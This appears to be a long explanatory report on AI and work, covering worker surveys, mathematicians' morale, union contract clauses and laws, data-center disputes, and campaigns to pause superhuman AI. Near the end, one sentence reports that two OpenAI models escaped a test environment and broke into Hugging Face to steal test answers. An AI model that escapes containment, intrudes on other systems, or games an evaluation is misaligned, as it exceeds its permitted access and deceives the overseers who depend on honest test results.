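Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI specialists judge how well the AI of early 2025 could do each task. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with how much workers wanted the tasks automated. Workers wanted to keep many tasks that AI could already do and to give up many that it couldn't yet do.

Start-ups don't seem to be focusing on the tasks that workers want automated. When Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products might do, 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers didn't much want automated. The number of companies per task was about the same whether or not workers wanted the task automated. Investors seem to ignore workers' wishes rather than oppose them, presumably because employers buy the software.

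Workers also rated how much human involvement each task would need, on a scale from none to constant. They chose a higher level than the specialists did on 48% of tasks, the same level on 27% and a lower level on the rest. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the workers' most common answer was an equal partnership between the worker and AI.

Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively," which depends partly on how good AI is. They treat the answers as what workers want, but a worker who wants to be rid of her expense reports might still say that someone has to check them. If workers answered this way, part of their apparent preference for partnership will fade as AI improves, much as resistance to automating most occupations faded when Friis and Riley asked people to imagine better AI.

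For 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, the specialists most often judged that AI could do the task entirely on its own. Editors were the only workers who mostly said that constant human involvement was essential. The specialists said this of only two occupations, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, and within two years they turned out to be badly wrong about mathematicians.

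### Does AI take the drudgery or the good parts?

Workers who want AI to free up time for better work assume it will take the worse work. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* They had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations on 33 questions, such as whether the task called for new ideas, made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. They then used an index based on patents to compare tasks that AI is likely to affect with those it is less likely to affect.

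The tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first sketch of a layout, were more strongly associated with creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks, such as counseling a troubled student, involved noticing other people's emotions, meeting in person and building relationships.

This is a reason to doubt that AI will leave people with the best parts of their jobs, but the evidence is fairly weak. Ranjit and colleagues covered more than 10,000 tasks by having the language model GPT-4o answer as if it were a worker in each occupation. Its answers were close to those of real workers, but the finding about creativity disappeared when the researchers used only the human ratings. The differences were also small, and the researchers counted gaps of as little as 0.1 points on a five-point scale as meaningful. Exposure also includes tasks that AI would only speed up, and a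 designer whose first drafts take half as long may enjoy her job more.

The study also found that developers misjudge what workers want from software. Ranjit and colleagues asked 197 developers what an AI system for the same tasks should be like. Developers leaned toward polite systems, while workers leaned toward straightforward ones. The average gap was 1.6 points in the sectors where they clearly disagreed.

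### Mathematicians

Mathematicians have seen AI catch up with their core work unusually quickly. In February 2026, the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite safe" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) agreed but warned that this could quickly change. By October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) had written in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI produces decent and sometimes excellent results within an hour, with little or no human help.

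Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, estimated that autumn that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050. The proof came about a month later, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). If mathematicians this accomplished can misjudge their own field by more than 20 years, the 69% of American workers who aren't worried about their jobs could easily be wrong too.

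Three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of early-career mathematicians in October 2026. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, as background for a letter about AI, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions and brought in 268 responses from graduate students and postdocs. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main results:

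| Subject | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | Fell: about 70% | Rose: 9% |
| Motivation to do research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
| Getting a tenured job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |
| AI solving a problem they were working on | Very unhappy: 86 people | Very happy: 6 people |

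The survey asked young mathematicians whether their chance of staying had gone up or down over the last couple of months, so a fall from 95% to 90% counts the same as a fall from 95% to 10%. The 70% therefore doesn't mean that most are about to leave. People upset about AI were probably also more likely to fill in the questionnaire and pass it on. But the results are so lopsided that some of the demoralization must be real, and the respondents answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

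Funding problems, as well as AI, can discourage young researchers. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists in the United States after the government disrupted research funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. Some of the mathematicians may also have been worried about money. But they were describing a change since the summer of 2026, more than a year after the funding disruption began, and funding alone doesn't easily explain their drop in motivation.

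Many of these mathematicians pay for AI tools they dislike. More than 60% bought subscriptions with their own money, and about 17% spent $200 a month. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. As with Marta, the invented paralegal, their subscriptions are poor evidence that they are glad the tools exist.

Established mathematicians with tenure have less reason to worry than students, who still have to earn a salary and a reputation by producing results, which AI can now produce faster. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his stage of career. He has used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. But he also wants mathematicians to decide what they need to protect before it is "irreversibly destroyed."

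Etingof and Gerovitch think AI will reorient the mathematics profession rather than make it obsolete, and that departments should hire people on the basis of talks, discussion and mentoring as well as papers. This would help a student who understands mathematics deeply but can't outpublish a machine. It would not create more jobs, and universities would still need a reason to pay people to understand theorems that machines had proved.

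Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If the only goal were to produce mathematical truth, he says, society should fund whatever produces the most of it, whether that is a person, a computer model or a plank of wood. Other mathematicians would accept that conclusion, at least for the computer model. Better AI won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what mathematics is for.

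### Scientists

Surveys of scientists are more positive. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of the saved time on more research. Nearly half used AI every day.

The seven-hour figure is the scientists' own estimate, and nobody timed them with and without AI. Many of the study's researchers work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI, though not all their findings favor it. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check what AI produced.

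The backlog may help explain why scientists seem less gloomy than mathematicians. AI can propose a hundred drug candidates in an afternoon, but someone still has to grow the cells and run the tests. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI helps less with lab work. As untested hypotheses accumulate, people who can test them become more valuable. A mathematical proof needs no lab, and software can check it if it is written in a formal language. The two surveys also measured different things, and a scientist could save seven hours a week and still fear for her career.

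Other surveys suggest that scientists' use of AI is growing faster than their trust in it. In a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide, described by Aiken et al. (2026), 58% used AI in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the Americans thought it would improve the quality of their work. Researchers also differ in which AI tools they use. Of 1,260 social scientists Anthropic surveyed in early 2026, more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026).

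The most enthusiastic figure, which is also the least informative, comes from *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study in which 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were scientists enrolled in an OpenAI plan for academic researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) adds that there were only 250 of them, and that they had to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Many of the young mathematicians probably also expect faster discovery but don't welcome it.

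### How a useful tool can make a good job worse

Workers may have good reason to resist AI even if it can't replace them. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, show this with a model of a worker whose employer can see her results but not her effort. Careful work always succeeds, while careless work succeeds with probability q. If the employer pays her only for success, careful work is worth her while when

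w − cH ≥ q × w − cL, or w ≥ (cH − cL) / (1 − q)

Here w is her wage, and cH and cL are the effort that careful and careless work require of her. To get careful work, the employer often has to pay more than she could get elsewhere, and this premium makes it a good job. The alternative is a bad job, with low flat pay and no expectation of care.

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both careful and careless work easier, but careless work more so. A chatbot can produce a passable report in a minute, but making sure it is right may take almost as long as before. Workers are then more tempted to be careless, so the employer has to pay more to prevent carelessness and may decide that careful work is no longer worth the expense.

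In this example with invented numbers, success is worth 100 to the firm, careless work succeeds 60% of the time, and the worker's next-best option is worth 5 to her:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost of careful work | 30 | 28 |
| Effort cost of careless work | 10 | 2 |
| Wage needed to get careful work | 50 | 65 |
| Firm's profit if it offers the good job | 50 | 35 |
| Firm's profit if it offers the bad job | 45 | 53 |
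| Worker's pay minus effort in the job offered | 20 | 5 |

The firm offers the good job before AI and the bad job afterward. The firm gains 3 from the change and the worker loses 15, so it can't profitably pay her enough to make up for her loss. If her next-best option were worth 10 instead of 5, the firm's profit would fall from 50 to 48, and what she gets from the job would fall from 20 to 10.

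A firm that expected to lose from AI would rather keep it out, but may be unable to, because workers can use a chatbot without telling anyone. Each worker benefits from doing so as long as her pay stays the same. Where AI can't be introduced without workers' cooperation, the model predicts the strongest resistance in the jobs with the largest premiums to lose. German works councils, which represent employees inside a company, have legal rights to consultation and joint decisions that can give workers something close to a veto.

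The model shows only that this could happen. Its main assumption fits evidence that AI helps weaker performers most in writing and customer support, but AI that made careful checking much easier would have the opposite effect. The model also applies only while human care improves the result. If AI did all the work better alone, the firm wouldn't need to offer either job.

### Using AI less when someone is watching

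People also hold back from using AI because of how it makes them look. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), the economist David Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change her answer. A personnel specialist would rate the workers, and the best 30% would get a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

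Workers who knew that their use of AI was visible switched from their first answers in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for those whose use was private. This lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. All of them knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be with the same AI in the next job, so ignoring good advice could only hurt their chances.

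Almog then let workers choose one trait for public feedback on their profiles. More than twice as many chose to highlight confidence in their own judgment when the feedback would also show how much they had relied on AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records didn't make them more willing to use AI openly.

Their fear seems to have been justified. When Almog had returning workers rate each other, they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on their partner's accuracy. The effect could be larger or smaller for a surgeon or a lawyer than for someone sorting images for $10, but professionals have more of a reputation to lose, and their clients may question whether their services are worth the fee.

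These workers weren't trying to stop AI, and nothing in the experiment threatened to replace them, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which AI vendors report that employees "sabotage" their company's AI. A survey can produce an alarming number by counting real sabotage, such as entering false data to make a system fail, together with acts that aren't sabotage, such as ignoring a tool that makes mistakes, using an unapproved chatbot, or hiding how much one relies on AI. Vendors also have an interest in blaming staff when their products disappoint. To interpret such a survey, readers need to know which acts it counted, how many people admitted to each, and whether they thought the tool was any good.

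## What unions ask for and why they divide

In August 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to warn Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), about machines that would replace workers' judgment as well as their muscles. A large company had asked Wiener for advice on automatic controls. The system he would recommend was a cheap, fast computer connected to sensors and machinery, and he expected it to lead to "the factory without employees." In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he guessed that a crisis would come within 10 to 20 years, or within two if a war took workers into the military.

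Wiener had refused to advise the company, but he thought somebody else soon would. So he offered Reuther two options. The union could help produce the machines and secure the profits for labor, or it could try to suppress the ideas completely. He promised to back either one without pay.

Reuther replied with interest, but neither thing happened. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post on an online forum, reports that Wiener's approaches to unions never led to the joint planning he wanted. More than a million factory workers later lost their jobs to automation, including 160,000 UAW members. But national unemployment hardly rose, and the post calls Wiener's predictions naive. Commenters replied that he had been thinking of machines that make the average human brain worth little to an employer, and that nobody had built those yet. That defense is fair, and it makes the letter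 more relevant now than for most of the past 77 years.

Unions today mostly ask for a say in how employers use machines that other companies have built. They rarely ask for either of Wiener's options.

### How worries become demands

A union's demands usually start with complaints from members. A committee of workers turns the most common complaints into proposals, and negotiators take these to the employer. The members then vote on the result, and they may strike if the offer is poor. When a union wants something an employer can't grant, such as a new law, delegates at a convention vote on a resolution and the union's lobbyists take it to legislators.

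This process favors demands about how employers use AI. A hospital can promise not to replace its nurses with software, but it has no control over whether OpenAI builds a better model. American law requires unionized employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but it gives nurses no right to bargain with the company that makes the software.

Members also find it easier to agree about how AI is used than about whether to build it. A nurse who expects superhuman AI to cure cancer and a nurse who expects it to kill everyone can both vote for a clause that protects nursing jobs. And a ban on superhuman AI wouldn't save the job of a clerk whose employer can already buy software to do her work. She may lose her job even if the software does the work badly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for the August convention of AFSCME, a union of public employees,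 criticizes officials short of money for using AI tools "as an excuse" to cut jobs and services.

### Contract clauses

The best-known AI clauses came out of two Hollywood strikes in 2023, when writers stopped work for 148 days and actors for 118. Other workers have won different kinds of protection:

| Workers | What they won | What the contract leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers, 2023 | Studios can't treat AI text as a writer's work or make writers use AI | Whether studios may train AI on old scripts |
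| Film and television actors, 2023 | Studios need an actor's consent to make a digital copy, and must pay for it | Wholly synthetic performers, if studios first notify the union and bargain |
| Las Vegas casino workers, 2023 | Advance notice of new technology, retraining, and $2,000 in severance per year of service if it eliminates the job | Whether the casino brings in the technology |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2025 | No fully automated terminals until 2030 | Partly automated cranes |

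The casino clause compensates workers more than it deters employers. A bartender with ten years of service would get $20,000. If a machine saved the casino $50,000 a year in wages and benefits (an invented figure), the savings would cover the severance in about five months. The dockworkers' clause is much stronger because it forbids the machine, but they could win it only because a strike closes ports that shippers can't easily avoid. Hyundai's union in South Korea made a similar demand in January 2026, saying that no new robot could enter the factories without its agreement.

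AI can also weaken strikes, since a studio with a digital copy of an actor might keep filming without her. In 2025, video-game performers won the right to suspend consent for new uses of their digital copies during a strike.

These clauses bind only the employers who sign them, and only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. They also expire after a few years, which is a long time in AI development. The hardest problem is competition from companies that employ nobody the union could represent. A studio that made films entirely with AI would not need a writers' contract. If audiences liked its films, the studios that had signed would lose business, and their writers would lose work without anyone breaking the agreement.

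### Laws that require a human

Laws can protect workers who have no union and bind new competitors. Since 2004 California has limited how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse, with a maximum of two in intensive care. Because the law counts licensed nurses, a hospital can't meet the limit by buying software. Oregon's 2025 law is much weaker. It bars AI from using the title "nurse," which protects patients from being misled but doesn't stop a hospital from giving nurses' tasks to a machine.

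The Teamsters, whose members include many truck drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck, according to *Unions split over data centers, AI* (Bomey, 2026). In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require one in heavy autonomous trucks, but the governor vetoed both. Companies that make driverless vehicles reply that human drivers kill and injure too many people. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the truck company Aurora, adds that trucking is dangerous and bad for drivers' health.

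The companies' reply is strong if a truck is as safe without an operator as with one. A person who watches a machine for hours while nothing goes wrong may react too slowly when something does, so the operator might add little safety. The rule would still protect jobs, mainly by removing the savings that make driverless trucks attractive. Peter Finn of the Teamsters says getting rid of the driver is "literally the value proposition." But if driverless trucks turned out to be much safer, people would die on the roads because the rule had delayed the trucks, and legislators would have good reason to repeal it.

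Unions also seek laws that allow employers and others to use AI in decisions but let a person overrule it. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, wants states to stop AI from making health care decisions without human oversight. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress drafted a bill in 2024 that would give workers a right to human review of important decisions AI makes about them, though the draft has no legal force. Such rules do little if the reviewer has 30 seconds per case and a manager who expects agreement. In the US, unions also oppose federal preemption because it could override state laws.

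### Safety nets and shorter hours

Unions want support for workers who lose their jobs. In July 2026 delegates of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) voted to advocate a tax on AI developers, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026). The AFL-CIO wants government, employers and technology companies to share the cost of a stronger safety net.

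American workers have reason to doubt that such support would last. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 because Congress didn't renew it. The AFL-CIO says this has deprived nearly 200,000 workers of help. Sweden has a more durable arrangement. Under agreements with unions, employers fund councils that help laid-off workers find new jobs. This works well when other jobs are available, but it would help much less if AI could do nearly every office job.

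The UAW's president, Shawn Fain, wants a 32-hour week. If the total amount of work stayed the same, cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 would create 25% more jobs, enough to offset a 20% fall in the hours of human work employers need. But if weekly pay also stayed the same, each hour would cost employers 25% more, which would give them another reason to automate.

### What American unions said in 2026

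Union leaders' language about AI became much harsher in 2026, but most of their demands were still about how it is used. At a press conference in April, Senator Bernie Sanders, Fain and the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, attacked the "AI oligarchs." Shuler called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous," according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Yet Fain complained that a few billionaires wanted all the profits and said workers deserved their share, which is closer to Wiener's first option than his second.

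Forty organizations sent Congress a letter about AI and workers on April 28. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, led the effort with three other groups. The organizations asked for federal protections against discrimination, surveillance and job loss, as a minimum that states could exceed (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was sent, by May 7.

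The institute wants to stop companies from building superhuman AI until it is safe, but neither superhuman AI nor extinction appears in the letter. So the institute joined the unions' campaign on working conditions without the unions committing to its own. Unions of teachers, public employees, service workers and writers signed the letter. No building trades union signed in its own name, although many belong to the AFL-CIO, which did sign.

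In May the AFL-CIO published a poll in which more than 90% of working people favored job and privacy protections from AI. It also said workers overwhelmingly trusted unions over either political party to deliver those protections. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports a sample of 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members, but Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives 1,588 respondents. The stated margin of error, 2.9 points, matches the smaller sample but doesn't account for weighting.

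A slightly larger margin of error would make no difference to a result above 90%. A more serious weakness is that the poll tested the federation's own principles, and people readily endorse training and transparency when nobody mentions the drawbacks. The claim about trust also needs context. Among all voters, 38% rated unions positively and 12% negatively, which is a good balance but leaves half with no clear view.

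In June, the AFL-CIO's convention easily passed a resolution on jobs, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), with a long passage on AI. It demands that working people decide "how and whether" AI is developed and deployed. "Whether" could cover a refusal to build superhuman AI, but the eight principles that follow are about bargaining rights, copyright, training, civil rights and similar matters. The closest they come to AI development is a call for "worker voice" in research, which would let workers influence what companies build but not stop it.

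### Who gains from data centers

American unions disagree most openly about data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies need to train and run AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill that would impose a moratorium on building them until federal safeguards exist. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants back the bill, while the construction unions are fighting it.

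Construction workers badly need the work that data centers provide. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, while other private nonresidential construction was down nearly 8% in June from a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026). About a third of data-center construction is union work, three times the usual share in the industry, according to a survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). A branch of the electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

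In September, five construction unions, including the electricians and the plumbers, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in a coalition to prevent data center moratoriums in seven states. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in the coalition's own Ohio poll, 67% viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Opinion reversed when data centers pledged low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. This suggests that people want those benefits, but the poll doesn't show whether they would believe the pledge.

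Two union officials disagreed in newspapers over whether labor should support data centers. Don Slaiman of the electricians' union wrote in August that people who want to keep streaming films and banking online should support them. Tyler Turner, president of an office workers' union, answered that labor should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. Slaiman is right that a moratorium would also block computers for ordinary services. But people can already stream films and bank online, so his argument does little to justify the extra capacity companies want for more powerful AI.

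The benefits and harms also fall on different people. An electrician knows which site she works on for her wages, while an office worker who loses her job to AI can't trace the loss to a particular building. Superhuman AI might still be unable to pull cable through a wall, so over the next few years a halt to construction may threaten the electrician's job more than AI does. However, her work at each site ends once the building is finished.

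People who help make AI have still other interests. In 2023, content moderators in Nairobi, some of whom had screened disturbing text for ChatGPT, voted to form a union. They complained of low pay and psychological harm, and a halt to AI development would have ended that work without fixing either problem.

Jobs don't fully explain unions' positions. AI could replace some of what teachers do, yet the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, opposes a national moratorium on data centers. Pensions also matter, because many union members' retirement savings are partly invested in AI companies and would shrink if a halt to construction lowered those companies' share prices. The savings would also shrink if an AI bubble burst, a risk the AFT asked the Treasury secretary to investigate in September.

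The AFL-CIO's 65 member unions are on both sides of the dispute over data centers. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that the federation passed a resolution in June asking for data centers to be built with union labor and for their owners to pay their fair share of energy and water costs. Several leaders at the convention spoke against a moratorium, it adds. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organizer Stephen Lerner calls on the federation to choose a side and urges unions to join the opposition immediately. Doing so would align them with most of the public, but it could drive some of the most powerful members out of the federation.

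Jacobin suggests a compromise in which construction unions use their position to demand safety measures and job protections from AI companies. These unions have unusual power because AI companies can't train much larger models without electricians to build the data centers, whereas a strike by nurses or teachers wouldn't stop them. But the workers best placed to delay superhuman AI are also among those with the most to gain from the construction boom, and so far they have used their influence to keep it going.

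### Leaders who cooperate with AI companies

In 2025 the AFT and its New York City branch started an academy to train teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two workplace representatives in the New York branch objected that ordinary members had little say in the launch. In their letter, MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), they weren't hostile to the academy itself and agreed with Weingarten that educators should make AI serve students.

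Criticism sharpened after September 2026, when the AFT announced a safety and privacy standard for schools with Microsoft. According to AFT (2026), the agreement followed months of hard negotiation and created legally enforceable protections where governments had failed to act. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that Microsoft also funds the academy. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict of interest is real, because a union that depends on a company's money has a reason to treat it leniently. Still, teachers whose schools already use Microsoft's software probably gain more from an enforceable promise than from a boycott.

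Weingarten has criticized the companies' main project despite the money. In a September column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" were no longer science fiction. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes the sentence. Such a statement is unusual for the leader of a large union, since the April letter and the June resolution both covered only jobs, rights and harms from existing kinds of AI.

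On December 1, Weingarten (2026) went further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, calling for an immediate pause on developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, until there are enforceable and independently verified safeguards. She also called for a ban on AI that improves itself without human direction, and gave no condition for lifting it. In the same article, she defended AI that helps teachers teach or nurses care for patients.

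These positions are compatible with Weingarten's opposition to a data-center moratorium, because a government could restrict the most dangerous models and still let companies build data centers for ordinary ones. It would have to inspect what those data centers were doing, which is much harder than checking whether they are being built. Weingarten called for a pause in her own name, so her call isn't evidence that the AFT's 1.8 million members want one. In July, the union's delegates voted for measures including limits on AI in schools, protections in contracts and the tax on developers.

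## Campaigns to stop, slow or speed up superhuman AI

In December 2026, Randi Weingarten, a major union leader, called for a pause, which AI safety campaigners had been demanding since 2023. These campaigners worry mainly that people will lose control of AI. Some want to ban superhuman AI, while others only want the means to slow down if necessary. Investors and some AI executives fund campaigns against most such restrictions. Some critics of the industry think this debate distracts from the harm AI already does.

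### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 experts signed it, according to Fortune (2023), including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Elon Musk also signed, in the same month he incorporated his own AI company. No leading company stopped training more powerful systems in response to the letter.

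Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They gave up little by signing, because the statement didn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

The next major statement demanded much more than the last. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in." Even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would therefore need the public's approval.

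The early signatories varied widely in politics and profession. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on October 22, 2025, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000. The count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected. Anyone can sign online, so the total doesn't show what share of the public agrees.

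The announcement defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, but the statement's preamble refers to "essentially all" of them. AI that outperformed everyone at 60% of tasks would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second, so a legislature would have to choose between them.

It's also unclear who would decide that scientists agree, and how many dissenters would block a consensus. Scientists may be unable to agree that superhuman AI is safe until somebody has built one to test. Engineers can show that a reactor design is safe before anyone builds it, but they understand reactors far better than anyone understands AI. Public buy-in is also hard to measure. American support for stopping or not building advanced AI ranged from 21% to 64% depending on the question, so a government could probably find one poll that met the condition and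 another that didn't.

Other critics think no ban could work. *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»* (Alvy, 2025) compares a ban to banning rain in Galicia, one of the wettest parts of Spain. The comparison goes too far, because superhuman AI, unlike rain, requires people to build data centers. But a ban would need the cooperation of every country able to build superhuman AI, and the statement doesn't explain how to get it.

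The statement's supporters describe it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," just a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in the same announcement that experts "want to ban it." The statement calls for a prohibition that would last until certain conditions are met, and would be permanent if they never were. Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone in the institute's survey who didn't choose the fastest option, even those who were happy with normal business development.

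In 2026 campaigners began to focus on how companies build AI. After several heads of state called for control of the most advanced models, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. An advantage of such limits is that they could apply before superhuman AI exists. But AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, so regulators would have to decide how much help from AI is too much.

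### Protesters, lobbyists and pollsters

Four of the best-known groups have overlapping goals but use very different methods:

| Group | What it wants | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause on the most advanced AI | Lawful protests and letters to politicians |
| StopAI | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Civil disobedience, such as blocking office doors |
| ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence | Private briefings for legislators, public petitions and advertising |
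| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition until its two conditions hold | Open letters, commissioned polls and advertising |

The protests are growing but still small. PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on November 21, 2026, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two weeks later, the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds through London to demand controls on AI and an end to the expansion of data centers. In October, American activists held a nationwide protest calling for Congress to act and for a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Far more people tell pollsters that they want AI to stop than attend protests, though most people who hold an opinion never march for it.

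StopAI's members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. Others have used similar tactics. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 after a two-hour occupation. Civil disobedience attracts more press coverage per person than a march, but it is riskier for the movement. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with StopAI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence.

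ControlAI's work in Canada shows that one person can reach many legislators without a crowd. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes giving more than 200 briefings of at least half an hour since July 2025. They reached over 135 of Canada's roughly 428 members of parliament and senators, and more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. If all of these supporters attended a briefing, about three in ten of those briefed signed.

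That is impressive for a single campaigner, but he reported the figures himself, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic. Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than passing a law. In September, more than 70 British lawmakers from both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to back a bill banning superintelligence, and the government replied that this wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

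Campaigners also try to reach people who wouldn't read an open letter. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a pledge promoted by YouTube creators who claim a combined 300 million-plus subscribers. Its signatories want a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver their names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Many viewers subscribe to several of these channels, so the number of people reached must be much smaller than 300 million.

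The groups have very different amounts of money. In 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute assets then worth about $665 million, and in February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar American campaign for AI regulation. By contrast, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes grassroots groups as very underfunded. The article isn't a neutral assessment, because Gates used to run one of these groups, the groups wrote most of the descriptions of themselves, and the article is partly an appeal for donations.

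### Warnings from inside the companies

Some of the most influential calls to slow down have come from people who build AI. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing," according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). The next month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

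A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,324 signatures within days, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools needed to slow AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

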